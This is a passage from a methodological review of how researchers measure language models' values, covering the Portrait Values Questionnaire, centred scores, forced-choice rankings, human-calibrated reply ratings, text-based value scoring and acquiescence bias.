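Researchers then have to convert the replies into numbers. Some accept only a number as a reply, as Zhang and Han did when they gave the full Schwartz Value Survey to 30 models from ten developers, according to a table of instruments in *GYROval* (2026). Wightman and colleagues asked for a number but let the models reply freely, then used a program with fixed rules to extract the answer. They checked by hand 127 replies that were not a single number and found that the program had handled 97.6% of them correctly. Most of these replies were refusals or invalid answers, so the program mainly had to detect that there was no answer to extract.

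Refusal rates among the ten models ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight survey questions, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions, because at least one model had refused them on all 20 attempts. Dropping a question for every model ensures that all ten are compared on the same questions, but one model's refusals can eliminate a question that the other nine answered.

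Missing answers distort the results more when a model refuses only some kinds of portrait. If it declines to compare itself with people who want power, it has no power score, and its other scores may also change because of how researchers usually calculate them.

### The centred score

Researchers centre the scores because some respondents rate nearly every portrait highly. Let m be the mean rating of the portraits for one value, and M the mean rating of all portraits in the same run. The centred score c is then

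c = m − M

Take a short questionnaire with three values and three portraits for each, rated from 1 to 6.

| Value | Ratings | Mean (m) | Centred score (m − M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | +1.78 |
| Achievement | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | +0.44 |
| Power | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 | −2.22 |

The nine ratings add up to 35, so M is 35 ÷ 9 = 3.89. Benevolence and achievement are above this respondent's average, and power is well below it.

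Centring removes a uniform lean toward one end of the scale, the simplest form of response bias. Suppose one model's mean ratings for three values are 5, 4 and 2, and another's are 6, 5 and 3. The second model's ratings are all one point higher, perhaps only because it agrees more readily. Subtracting each model's overall mean turns both sets into +1.33, +0.33 and −1.67, which is right if the aim is to compare the models' priorities.

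Centring removes information about absolute strength. Ratings of 4, 3 and 1 would produce the same three centred scores, so the scores do not show whether a model endorses benevolence strongly or only more than the alternatives. For example, when Rozen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as people with various names, six of the nineteen values received the same centred score, 0.66. GPT-4 may have rated all the portraits for those values 6, with an overall mean of 5.34, or all of them 5, with an overall mean of 4.34. If it rated them 6, the top of the scale, the questionnaire could not have shown which of the six values it ranked first.

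Centred scores also depend on one another. If the power ratings in the table rise to 5, 5 and 4, the overall mean becomes 4.89 and benevolence falls from +1.78 to +0.78, although its own ratings have not changed. If the model refuses to rate the power portraits, the mean of the remaining six ratings is 5.0, and achievement drops from +0.44 to −0.67. A reader who saw only the centred scores might conclude that the model had rated achievement lower than before. Two profiles are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of answered portraits, and adding values to an inventory or removing them changes the scores of the others.

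### What PVQ runs found

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues ran an early study of this kind in August 2023 on Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They were interested in mental health care, where a chatbot's values might clash with a patient's. They compared the models' centred scores with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using the middle score among the groups as the benchmark.

All four models scored above the benchmark on universalism and below it on achievement, power and face (protecting one's public image). All except GPT-3.5 also scored above the benchmark on self-direction. The models' scores differed on benevolence and conformity.

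The statistical tests behind these comparisons are weaker than they look. They treat ten runs of one model as a sample and compare its distance from the benchmark with the variation among those runs. If a model gives almost the same answers every time, even a tiny difference from people will be statistically significant. A significant result shows that the difference is repeatable under that prompt, but not that it is large or that another prompt would produce it.

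Rozen and colleagues provide a partial check, since they used different prompts and mostly different models. Their plain prompt produced answers poorly suited to building a profile. The models either barely varied between runs or gave conflicting answers to portraits of the same value, and GPT-4's ranking had almost no correlation with the human one. Prompts that assigned a character worked better, and many combinations of prompt and model had a correlation with the human ranking above 0.8. The next table gives some of the centred scores from models answering at temperature 0 as people with assigned names.

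| Value | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.56 | 0.87 |
| Self-direction in action | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.37 | 0.66 | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| Universalism: nature | −0.10 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| Stimulation | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.68 | −0.03 |
| Power: dominance | −1.40 | −2.82 | −2.98 | −2.39 |

The models in the table score higher than people on tolerance and on nature, and much lower on dominance. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found the same lean toward universalism and away from power with a very different prompt, so it probably does not come from the wording alone. The models' high correlations with the human ranking can obscure this difference. People and GPT-4 both rank dominance last of the nineteen values, but GPT-4's score for it is twice as far below its average as people's score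 is below theirs. All of these models are now old, so the finding about universalism and power is useful only as a starting point for testing current ones.

### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University published a larger comparison in August 2026. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Besides the 21 portraits, the questions covered trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights. The human answers came from 50,116 people in 30 countries, who took the survey in 2023 and 2024. The group chose the European Social Survey partly because researchers have used the World Values Survey so often that its questions and results are probably in the models' training data.

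The study measures how close a model's answers are to each person's and does not report a value profile for any model. For each question, the researchers divide the distance between the two answers by the number of answer options and subtract the result from 1, so identical answers score 1. They then average these scores over the questions. Across all respondents, the models' mean scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest.

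These scores use raw answers, so a tendency to rate everything high or low affects them. Suppose a model rates three portraits 5, 4 and 2 on a six-point scale. A respondent who has the same priorities but rates each portrait one point higher (6, 5 and 3) gets an agreement score of 0.83. Another respondent, who rates the portraits 4, 5 and 2, reverses the model's first and second priorities but gets 0.89. The measure is reasonable for finding whose stated answers a model's replies resemble, but it can't replace a comparison of priorities.

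This scoring method also favors answers near the middle of the scale. On a question answered from 0 to 10, an answer of 5 is at most five steps from anyone else's and scores at least 0.55, while an answer of 10 can score as low as 0.09. Wightman and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest agreement scores, tend to answer near the middle. Some of their lead may therefore come from cautious answers rather than shared values.

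The researchers put more weight on differences between groups of people, which are more reliable. The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education and higher incomes, and further from those of religious people. Among national groups, Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.09. They also calculated scores for a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint, to check whether a model with no opinions would produce the same pattern. It did not reproduce the main differences.

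The group differences also depended little on which of a model's answers the researchers happened to sample. When they resampled the models' answers as well as the respondents, the pattern held, but the overall scores became much less certain. Resampling only the fifty thousand respondents had given DeepSeek V4 a 95% interval of 0.608 to 0.609. Resampling both widened it to 0.594 to 0.650, partly because the set of usable questions also varied. Having so many respondents does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the model's answers.

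For the six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and the two versions of Mistral Medium, a respondent's country explained much less of the variation in agreement with the model on the 21 portraits than on the full set of questions. Much of the difference between Bulgarians and Swedes in their agreement with these models therefore seems to come from opinions on public issues rather than from Schwartz's values. A study that counts all 47 questions as "values" will find larger national differences than one that uses only the portraits.

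### Turning survey answers into Schwartz values

Zhang and colleagues profiled models on Schwartz's ten values using 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which were not written to measure those values. They placed each question in 625 situations, made by combining five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. A model's profile summarizes its answers across these situations, whereas a PVQ profile usually comes from a single neutral prompt.

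The researchers asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) which of the ten values each question involved, and assigned the question to each value that most of the models named. They converted each answer to a number from 0 to 1 based on its position on the answer scale. A respondent's score for a value was the mean of these numbers over all questions assigned to that value.

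Zhang and colleagues' own example shows how this can go wrong. One question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, and the researchers treat such agreement as a sign of high confidence. But they list no votes for benevolence, the obvious candidate in Schwartz's theory, which covers the welfare of people close to oneself. Stimulation and conformity also belong to opposite ends of one of Schwartz's two axes, so anyone who answers "very important" gets full marks on this question for two values that are supposed to conflict.

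Agreement among five models is also weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts, because developers train the models on similar text. A different panel might also produce different votes. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), two models labeled the same 588 morals that people had drawn from stories. GPT-4o labeled 35.9% of them as containing none of Schwartz's ten values, compared with 4.8% for Gemini. At least four of the five models on Zhang and colleagues' panel were also among those the study profiled, so they helped build the scale used to measure them.

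Zhang and colleagues do not centre the scores. They sorted the human respondents into five types, and one of these, the Quiet Conformist, scores low on all ten values and makes up 24.4% of the sample. In a PVQ study, centring would remove most of such a pattern, because rating everything low doesn't show which values a person puts first. About 92% of the squared distance between models and people comes from differences in average scores, and without centring, some of that could also be a general readiness to choose favourable answers.

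### Whether the survey profiles match PVQ profiles

The study's main table ranks three values for each model, described in the caption as dominant. For the human types, the dominant values are those with the highest mean scores, according to the methods section. Stimulation ranks first for nine of the twelve closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Universalism ranks first for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and achievement ranks first for Claude Opus 4.6.

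However, the table contradicts the text in at least two places. The text describes the largest human type, the Curious Idealist, as high in stimulation and self-direction, but its row lists power, universalism and conformity. The text describes the Driven Achiever as high in power and self-direction, but its row lists universalism, tradition and conformity. Either these rows contain errors or the caption describes the columns incorrectly. The rows for the models may be correct, but a reader can't rely on them without recomputing the scores from the data.

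Taken at face value, the model rankings differ considerably from the PVQ rankings. When Rozen and colleagues had six models answer as named people at temperature 0, stimulation ranked between 12th and 15th of nineteen values for every model. The two studies agree somewhat on universalism, which ranks high for Gemini models in both. The comparison is loose because the two groups tested different model versions and only one assigned names, but a new version alone seems unlikely to explain stimulation's rise from 12th or lower to first place.

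The human scores suggest that the instruments are the larger cause. In the PVQ data from 49 cultural groups, the two main forms of power, dominance and control of resources, rank last. In Zhang and colleagues' table, power ranks second for the average respondent to the World Values Survey. People did not reverse their priorities between the two surveys, so either this row is also wrong or the score called "power" measures something else.

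The power score may also depend on very few questions. When the researchers tried to shift the values of two small models, nearly every change in the power score was close to a multiple of one-sixth. An average over two questions with four options each would change in steps of that size. If the score depends on only two questions, their subject matter could easily determine where power ranks.

This affects the study's conclusion that most leading models are closest to the rarest human type, the Dynamic Challenger, which Zhang and colleagues describe as having an extreme power orientation. PVQ studies found that the models they tested were unusually low in power, and power is not among the top three values of any closed model in Zhang and colleagues' table. Until someone gives the same people or models both sets of questions and correlates the scores, it is safer to read these profiles as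 summaries of World Values Survey answers than as measurements of Schwartz's values.

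## Scoring values from choices and free text

A questionnaire score depends on how a model describes itself. Researchers who distrust these descriptions can instead make the model choose between values, ask it to rate replies to everyday questions, or score the text it writes. These methods usually still use an existing list of values, most often Schwartz's ten, so they miss any value the list omits.

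### From choices to a ranking

Suppose a researcher gives a model 90 dilemmas in which one option serves security and the other benevolence, and the model chooses security in 60 of them. In 60 further dilemmas, benevolence competes with power and wins 45. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from head-to-head results, puts all three values on one scale by giving each a positive strength. If value A has strength a and value B has strength b, the probability of choosing A is

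P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

Security beat benevolence two to one, so its strength is twice as large. Benevolence beat power three to one. If power's strength is 1, benevolence's is 3 and security's is 6. The formula predicts that security would beat power in 6/7 of dilemmas, or 86%, although the researcher never compared the two. With more values, one set of strengths rarely matches all the results exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

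The probabilities depend only on the ratios between strengths, so strengths of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same probabilities. Like centred scores, the strengths therefore show a model's priorities but not how much it cares about any value. A ranking alone also doesn't show how large the gaps are. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which used the formula to rank models on marketing ideas, the top model would beat the bottom one in only about 61% of comparisons.

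The formula assumes that all the choices reflect one order of priority. If a model prefers security to benevolence in 80% of dilemmas, benevolence to power in 80%, and power to security in 80%, the best-fitting strengths are all equal, and the model looks indifferent despite having three clear preferences. A researcher can catch this by reporting the results for each pair next to the ranking. A tendency to pick the first option also distorts the strengths. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI systems by users' choices between data analyses, corrects for this by adding a term for position to the formula.

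Many dilemmas involve more than two values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a method for scoring choices in 3,000 dilemmas about AI risks, where several values may support each action. When a model chooses an action, each value supporting it gets a win, and each value supporting the rejected action gets a loss. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, then places 16 values on one scale. If truthfulness and justice both support the chosen action, both gain even if only one of them mattered to the choice. The method would be unable to distinguish two values that always appear on the same side, however many dilemmas the model answered.

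### 366,120 choices by eight models

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, April 2026) used forced choice on a much larger scale. It reports 366,120 choices by eight models, most of them small and inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Only 113,400 of the main choices were about Schwartz's ten values, and most of the others were about which type of evidence or which source a model would trust.

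Ten values form 45 pairs. Lee placed each pair in seven professional fields, including medicine, law and defense, and varied how severe the consequences were and how soon the decision was due. Each combination came in five versions, for 14,175 value choices per model. The prompt named and described the two values and set the conditions. The model made up a fitting dilemma and chose an option. Lee had the model write the dilemmas to avoid stories that happened to make one side more sympathetic.

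A value's score is its win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. Lee did not fit a Bradley-Terry model, but this probably makes little difference to the order of the values, because all pairs were equally common in Lee's design. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that, under this condition, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average win rate, even if the choices depend on circumstances that the model leaves out.

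| Model | Universalism, all fields | Security, all fields | Power, defense only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.1% | 86.0% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.9% | 89.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 93.6% | 88.7% | 42.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.2% | 77.7% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | 86.6% | 89.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 86.0% | 97.0% | 46.7% |
| Mimo V2 Flash | 85.5% | 89.7% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 73.8% | 88.9% | 65.9% |

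Four models ranked universalism first and four ranked security first. Lee treats this as a split between two kinds of model, but the two values are only 3.2 points apart for Gemini. Benevolence came third for every model except Grok, which ranked self-direction second. Hedonism or power came last for every model. The high rank of universalism and the low rank of power match the questionnaire studies by Rozen and colleagues and by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues.

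The field strongly affected the results. Grok chose power in 42.8% of its choices overall and in 65.9% of those about defense. Claude Haiku's win rate for hedonism rose from 28.2% overall to 49.4% in medicine, where pleasure may have meant comfort or quality of life. An overall ranking is an average over the seven fields, so it depends on which fields are included. All eight models also chose security more often when the decision was urgent.

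The dilemmas, which each model wrote for itself, are the weakest part of the design. No two models answered the same questions, and a model that favors security may write stories in which security is the sensible choice. Because the prompt named the values, a model could also have reacted to the word "power" and hardly considered the story. Outsiders cannot easily check either possibility because Lee's organization keeps the scenario texts and scoring algorithms private.

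Lee measured consistency in two ways. When models received the same prompt again three to four weeks later, they made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Across the five versions of a dilemma, they made the same choice all five times in 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. The second measure is strict because one different choice makes the whole set inconsistent. Even a model that picked its preferred value 90% of the time in every dilemma would make the same choice all five times in only 59% of cases.

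Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every case. With only two options, random choices would give the same result, so this agreement doesn't support Lee's conclusion that the models have genuine preferences.

The study's explanation of the inconsistent cases is also doubtful. Lee says that models were least consistent when two values were close together on Schwartz's circle, such as security and universalism, and most consistent when they were far apart, such as hedonism and universalism, but both pairs are three steps apart. A simpler explanation is that hedonism nearly always loses to universalism, while security and universalism are both strong, so small changes in the story can change which one a model chooses. The study's main finding, which value comes first, is therefore the one most sensitive to wording.

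### Replies calibrated on people

In a forced choice, the researcher decides which value each option represents. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to use data to make these assignments instead. They collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts or the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each question, which gave 520 query-response pairs.

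About 46 people rated each pair by answering "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" on the PVQ's six-point scale. They also filled in the 21-portrait PVQ. The researchers tied a pair to a value if ratings of its reply had a statistically significant correlation, above 0.3 or below −0.3, with the raters' own scores for that value. In one pair, a student asks whether to stay friends with someone who has started using drugs, and the reply suggests bringing in a trusted adult. People who said this reply was closer to their own thoughts tended to score higher on conformity (a correlation of 0.53) and lower on self-direction (−0.36).

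The researchers chose this method because they distrusted labels that annotators assign by reading. They took 20 items from each of two older collections, ValueNet and FULCRA, and had 40 people respond to each item. Only one ValueNet item and two FULCRA items correlated with the value on their label. One ValueNet item, about buying someone gifts from Amazon Prime, was labeled "universalism" but appealed more to people who scored low on that value.

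The other labels may still be correct despite this result, because a correlation can appear only if people disagree about an item. If nearly everyone endorsed a reply that urges kindness to strangers, the ratings would correlate with nothing, even though the reply clearly expresses a value. The method also produces false correlations. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.3 arises by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers tested 520 pairs against ten values. Of these 5,200 tests, 549 passed, and around 220 could have passed by chance.

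To profile a model, Han and colleagues asked it the same question about each reply, using six prompts that varied the wording and the order of the answer options. They averaged the ratings of the replies tied to each value and centred the scores. Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction scored high, while tradition, power and achievement scored low. The results for power were similar across all three methods, but universalism was close to neutral for most models here, at or near the top in Lee's study and high in the PVQ runs.

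### Whether the calibration carries over

People who like a certain reply may also score high on achievement because both tendencies are more common in people who are young, sociable or short of time. A model has no age or circumstances that could link its answers in this way. The score means the same thing in a model only if the content of the reply links it to achievement, and in some of the published examples it apparently doesn't.

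One reply advises a user who asks about loneliness to get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. People who liked this reply tended to score low on benevolence (−0.34), the value that covers close relationships in Schwartz's theory, and high on achievement (0.49). A model that rates the advice "very much like me" therefore raises its achievement score. Similarly, agreeing with a reply that defines love as connection, shared experience and dedication counts toward the power score.

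Han and colleagues partly tested the carry-over by telling GPT-4o to hold a particular value and measuring its profile again. When they told it to prioritize universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, the score for that value rose more than any other. When they told it to prioritize benevolence, the benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while the security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o does not understand benevolence deeply. The result may equally mean that the benevolence items do not measure benevolence in a model, or that GPT-4o's score was already too high to rise much.

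Their comparison of demographic groups has the same ambiguity. GPT-4o scored 0.51 higher on conformity when it answered as a man than when it answered as a woman, while the difference between European men and women is 0.02. The researchers take this as evidence of gender bias in the model. But the human scores come from PVQ portraits and the model's from the new items, so part of the gap could come from the items. Giving the model both instruments in each role would help separate the two explanations.

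Value Portrait uses questions much closer to what users ask than the PVQ's portraits are. But the model being tested only rates replies that GPT-4o wrote, and its own answers to the same questions may be quite different.

### Reading values off text

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) scores the values in what models write. Its method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, works on any text, including a person's blog. A language model first splits the text into short statements that each express one evaluative view, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A second model, ValueLlama, then judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value and, if so, whether it supports or opposes that value. ValueLlama is a small Llama model trained on questionnaire items and on statements labeled by people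 and models.

ValueLlama identifies statements relevant to a value, such as security. The score of each relevant statement is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it.

| Statement | Supports | Opposes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.85 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 |

The text's security score is the mean of the three, 0.22. If no statement is relevant, the text gets no score for that value.

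This average measures how favorably a text treats a value, but not how often the value comes up. A model that mentions security once, favorably, can score higher than one that mentions it in every answer with some reservations. The effect appears in the scores Ye and colleagues published for 17 models. They had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions for each value, so the questions raised every topic. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on spirituality and 0.85 on concern for others. No model scored below 0.85 on spirituality, which surely reflects politeness toward the subject more than its importance to the models. Achievement, one of the lowest-scoring values in Value Portrait, scored at least 0.87 for every model in this study.

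ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and direction 91.5% of the time, on statements for 50 values that it had not seen in training. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8% and 87.5% with the same prompt. Of the 200 test statements, 146 supported their value, so a program that always answered "supports" would have been right about direction 73% of the time. The statements came from psychological questionnaires, whose items are meant to express one idea clearly, so ordinary chatbot replies are likely to be harder to judge.

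Ye and colleagues also compared their scores for 791 blogs with scores from an established dictionary method, which counts words associated with each value. The two methods' scores for the same value had correlations between about 0.00 and 0.14. Ye and colleagues consider this support for their method because most of the correlations have the expected sign. But with correlations this small, a blog's score from one method is almost no help in predicting its score from the other. The weak correlations may be due to the dictionary method, which cannot distinguish whose money or whose goal a writer is describing, but the comparison still does little to confirm the new scores.

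### The comparison with questionnaires

Ye and colleagues also gave the 17 models ordinary questionnaires and ValueBench's advice-style questions. They compared these two methods with text scoring on pairs of values from different theories that should correlate, such as hedonism and indulgence. The average correlation across four such pairs was 0.57 for text scoring, 0.21 for questionnaires and −0.01 for ValueBench. In the questionnaire scores, almost all of Schwartz's values correlated positively with one another, which suggests that some models gave higher ratings throughout.

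Text scoring's advantage here may have nothing to do with the models' values. ValueLlama has learned from its training data which values go together. If it tends to score statements that support hedonism as also supporting indulgence, the two scores will correlate whatever values the models have. Ye and colleagues themselves suggest that these learned associations help make the scores coherent. Having people score a sample of the same statements would show how much of the coherence comes from the scorer.

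The researchers then used each method's scores to predict which of two models was safer according to SALAD-Bench, a safety test. Text scoring was right 85.6% of the time, ValueBench 67.8% and questionnaires 56.7%. However, the text scores came from the models' replies to 100 of SALAD-Bench's own prompts, and replies to dangerous requests should predict a safety rating better than questionnaire answers about tradition and pleasure. Each test involved only four models, and results varied widely between tests. The 85.6% came from scoring Hofstede's dimensions. With Schwartz's values, text scoring was right 73% of the time.

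### Recognizing the right value

Any method that scores values from text depends on the scorer recognizing which value a text expresses. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. One of the self-direction texts says that people should study and acquire knowledge on their own. The researchers asked 21 models to rank the three best-fitting values for each text, and analyzed the 20 models that usually gave a usable answer.

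The models' first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among their three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, got 85.9% right with its first choice. In about half of the errors (50.9%), the models chose a value next to the right one on the circle, twice as often as their general preferences for certain labels would produce.

Many errors between neighboring values run in one direction, so they don't cancel out and can distort a profile. The models labeled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They tended to read a demand for equal treatment of everyone as kindness toward particular people. They also mislabeled conformity as security much more often than security as conformity.

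If a chatbot expresses universalism in 20 replies and benevolence in 20, a scorer with these error rates would count about 15 replies for universalism and 25 for benevolence, ignoring all other mistakes. The chatbot would appear to care more about individuals than about humanity as a whole, and collecting more replies would make this false result look more certain. The size of the error also depends on the scorer. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B misclassified 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, so researchers using different scorers could report different priorities for the same chatbot.

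These figures probably overstate how well models recognize values in ordinary text. Chetvergov and colleagues had both ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini label 43,165 texts from a larger pool. The two models agreed on only 34%, partly because GPT-4.1-mini could also answer that no value applied. All 1,000 test texts come from that 34%. Even on these texts, two human labelers chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. Comparing the models with the human labelers is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people could consult definitions of the values while the models saw only the names. Text scorers also disagreed in the STONIC study.

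### Values in political texts

In most texts, a scorer also has to recognize when a sentence expresses no value. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used English news articles and party manifestos in which annotators had marked each sentence for Schwartz's nineteen values. About half of the sentences had no value label, and a few had more than one.

Yeste and Rosso report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed values and false detections and gives rare values the same weight as common ones. Three general-purpose language models that had not been trained on the task scored between 0.17 and 0.24. The best system, a much smaller model trained on 44,758 labeled sentences, reached 0.31. The general-purpose models are all old, and newer ones may do better. The scores are much lower than the Russian results, in large part because this task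 has nearly twice as many values and includes sentences that nobody selected for clarity.

Some sentences are ambiguous without the text around them. In one, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. Given only that sentence, the trained model labelled it as caring. Given the whole article and some notes on how to tell the values apart, it chose societal security, as the annotators had. The whole article improved the trained models' scores but lowered those of the general-purpose models. Short notes about the relevant values improved every model's score, usually by 0.02 or 0.03 points. A researcher who scores chatbot replies should therefore give the scorer definitions of the values and test whether adding the rest of the conversation helps.

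### When readers disagree

All these accuracy figures assume that a text has a correct label. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave 1,079 Americans a short training and had them rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of the nineteen values. The final data cover 5,211 posts. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Its raters all agreed that it expressed concern for all people and not tradition, but they disagreed about humility.

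Disagreement of this kind was common. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.20, where 1 means they put the nineteen values in the same order. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.17 with people's. Small disagreements lower the correlation sharply when a post expresses few values. If two people each see one faint value, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly below zero. The low figures still suggest that people read the same post in quite different ways.

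Readers' own values explain some of this. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, dominance and both kinds of security, how strongly readers held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. If language models do something similar, a scoring model's own leanings would affect the profile of every model it scores.

Training GPT-4o on posts that people largely agreed about raised its average correlation with individual raters to 0.29, higher than the correlation between two people. Adding each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.33. A scorer can thus learn to predict what a typical reader sees in a text or what a particular reader sees, and these two approaches can give the same chatbot different scores on a value such as humility. A published profile should therefore state whose reading the scorer was trained or tested to match.

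## Response bias and the stability of profiles

Text scores depend on whoever reads the text. In a questionnaire the model gives the score itself, but its answer may depend on the form of the question. A model that rates a portrait of a helpful person 5 may be responding to the helpfulness, or it may rate almost everything 5, which would be a response bias. The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that its effect in surveys is around 10%.

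### Separating a trait from a bias

Psychologists use reverse-worded items to detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while an acquiescent person tends to agree with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this idea as an equation. When respondent i answers item j, the answer is

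x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ_i is the respondent's trait, such as neuroticism. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. The bias b_i is positive if the respondent leans toward the high end of the scale and negative if they lean toward the low end. The term ε_ij is random noise.

Suppose a respondent has a trait of 4 and a bias of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3. Without noise, their answers average 4.5 on forward items and 2.5 on reverse items. Half the difference between these averages is 1, so the trait is one point above the midpoint. The mean of the two averages is 3.5, so the bias is half a point. A researcher who used only forward items would see 4.5 and could not distinguish a trait of 4.5 with no bias from a neutral trait of 3 with a bias of 1.5.

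The same reasoning works for a group of respondents. Each one's forward average is θ + b, and their reverse average is 2m − θ + b. If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the two correlate negatively. If they differ mostly in bias, both averages rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are independent of each other, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

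Cov(forward, reverse) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

The sign of the correlation ρ therefore shows which of the two has the larger variance, and the bias's share of their combined variance is (1 + ρ)/2.

### Fifty-six models and 29 instruments

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, asking each question in a new conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Across five traits, the correlation between average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Response bias thus explains 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

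Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive without those models. Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so a tendency to agree, which training might have produced, can't be the whole explanation.

These percentages describe differences between models. If all models had the same personality, even a tiny bias would account for all the variation between them. The result therefore weakens rankings of models more than it weakens claims about what models have in common. But it offers little support for those claims, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint.

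More capable models were less biased, but still biased. Among the 46 open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and newer models may be less biased still.

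Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries, bringing the total to 29 instruments. For models, the larger the share of reverse-worded items in an instrument, the less its items agreed with one another (a nearly perfect correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. On balanced instruments, it fell to around zero or below. The pattern held under ten ways of asking the questions, and the models' difficulty with words like "not" did not explain it.

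The study covered personality and risk, not values, so it doesn't show whether value questionnaires have the same problem. The design of the PVQ is a reason to suspect that they do.

### A questionnaire without reversed portraits

Every PVQ portrait describes someone who cares about the value it measures. For example, a benevolence portrait reproduced in *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes a person who finds it important to take care of those close to them. Answering "like me" therefore always raises the score, so a researcher can't use the PVQ alone to estimate a model's bias toward that answer. Similar ratings across the benevolence portraits don't rule out this bias, because it would also produce them.

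Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half the items, a simple remedy that they have not tested. On the PVQ, this would expose a habit of choosing high numbers but not a habit of choosing "like me", because those words would still count in favor of the value wherever they appeared on the scale. To detect the second habit, researchers would need new portraits of people who don't care about the value. They could start by giving a model the 21 portraits from the European Social Survey twice, once with the survey's own numbering and once with it reversed.

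### What centring removes

Most researchers who use the PVQ rely on centring to deal with bias, and for a uniform bias the algebra supports them. Let θ_v be the rating a model would give value v without any bias, and θ̄ the average of such ratings over all portraits. A bias of b raises both by the same amount, so the centred score is

c_v = (θ_v + b) − (θ̄ + b) = θ_v − θ̄

Centring a PVQ profile removes response bias of any size, as long as the bias shifts the answers to every portrait equally and the shifted answers still fit on the scale. It therefore protects against exactly the kind of bias in Meyer and colleagues' equation. This is an important advantage of the questionnaire, but it does not help studies that compare raw answers, such as those by Wightman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

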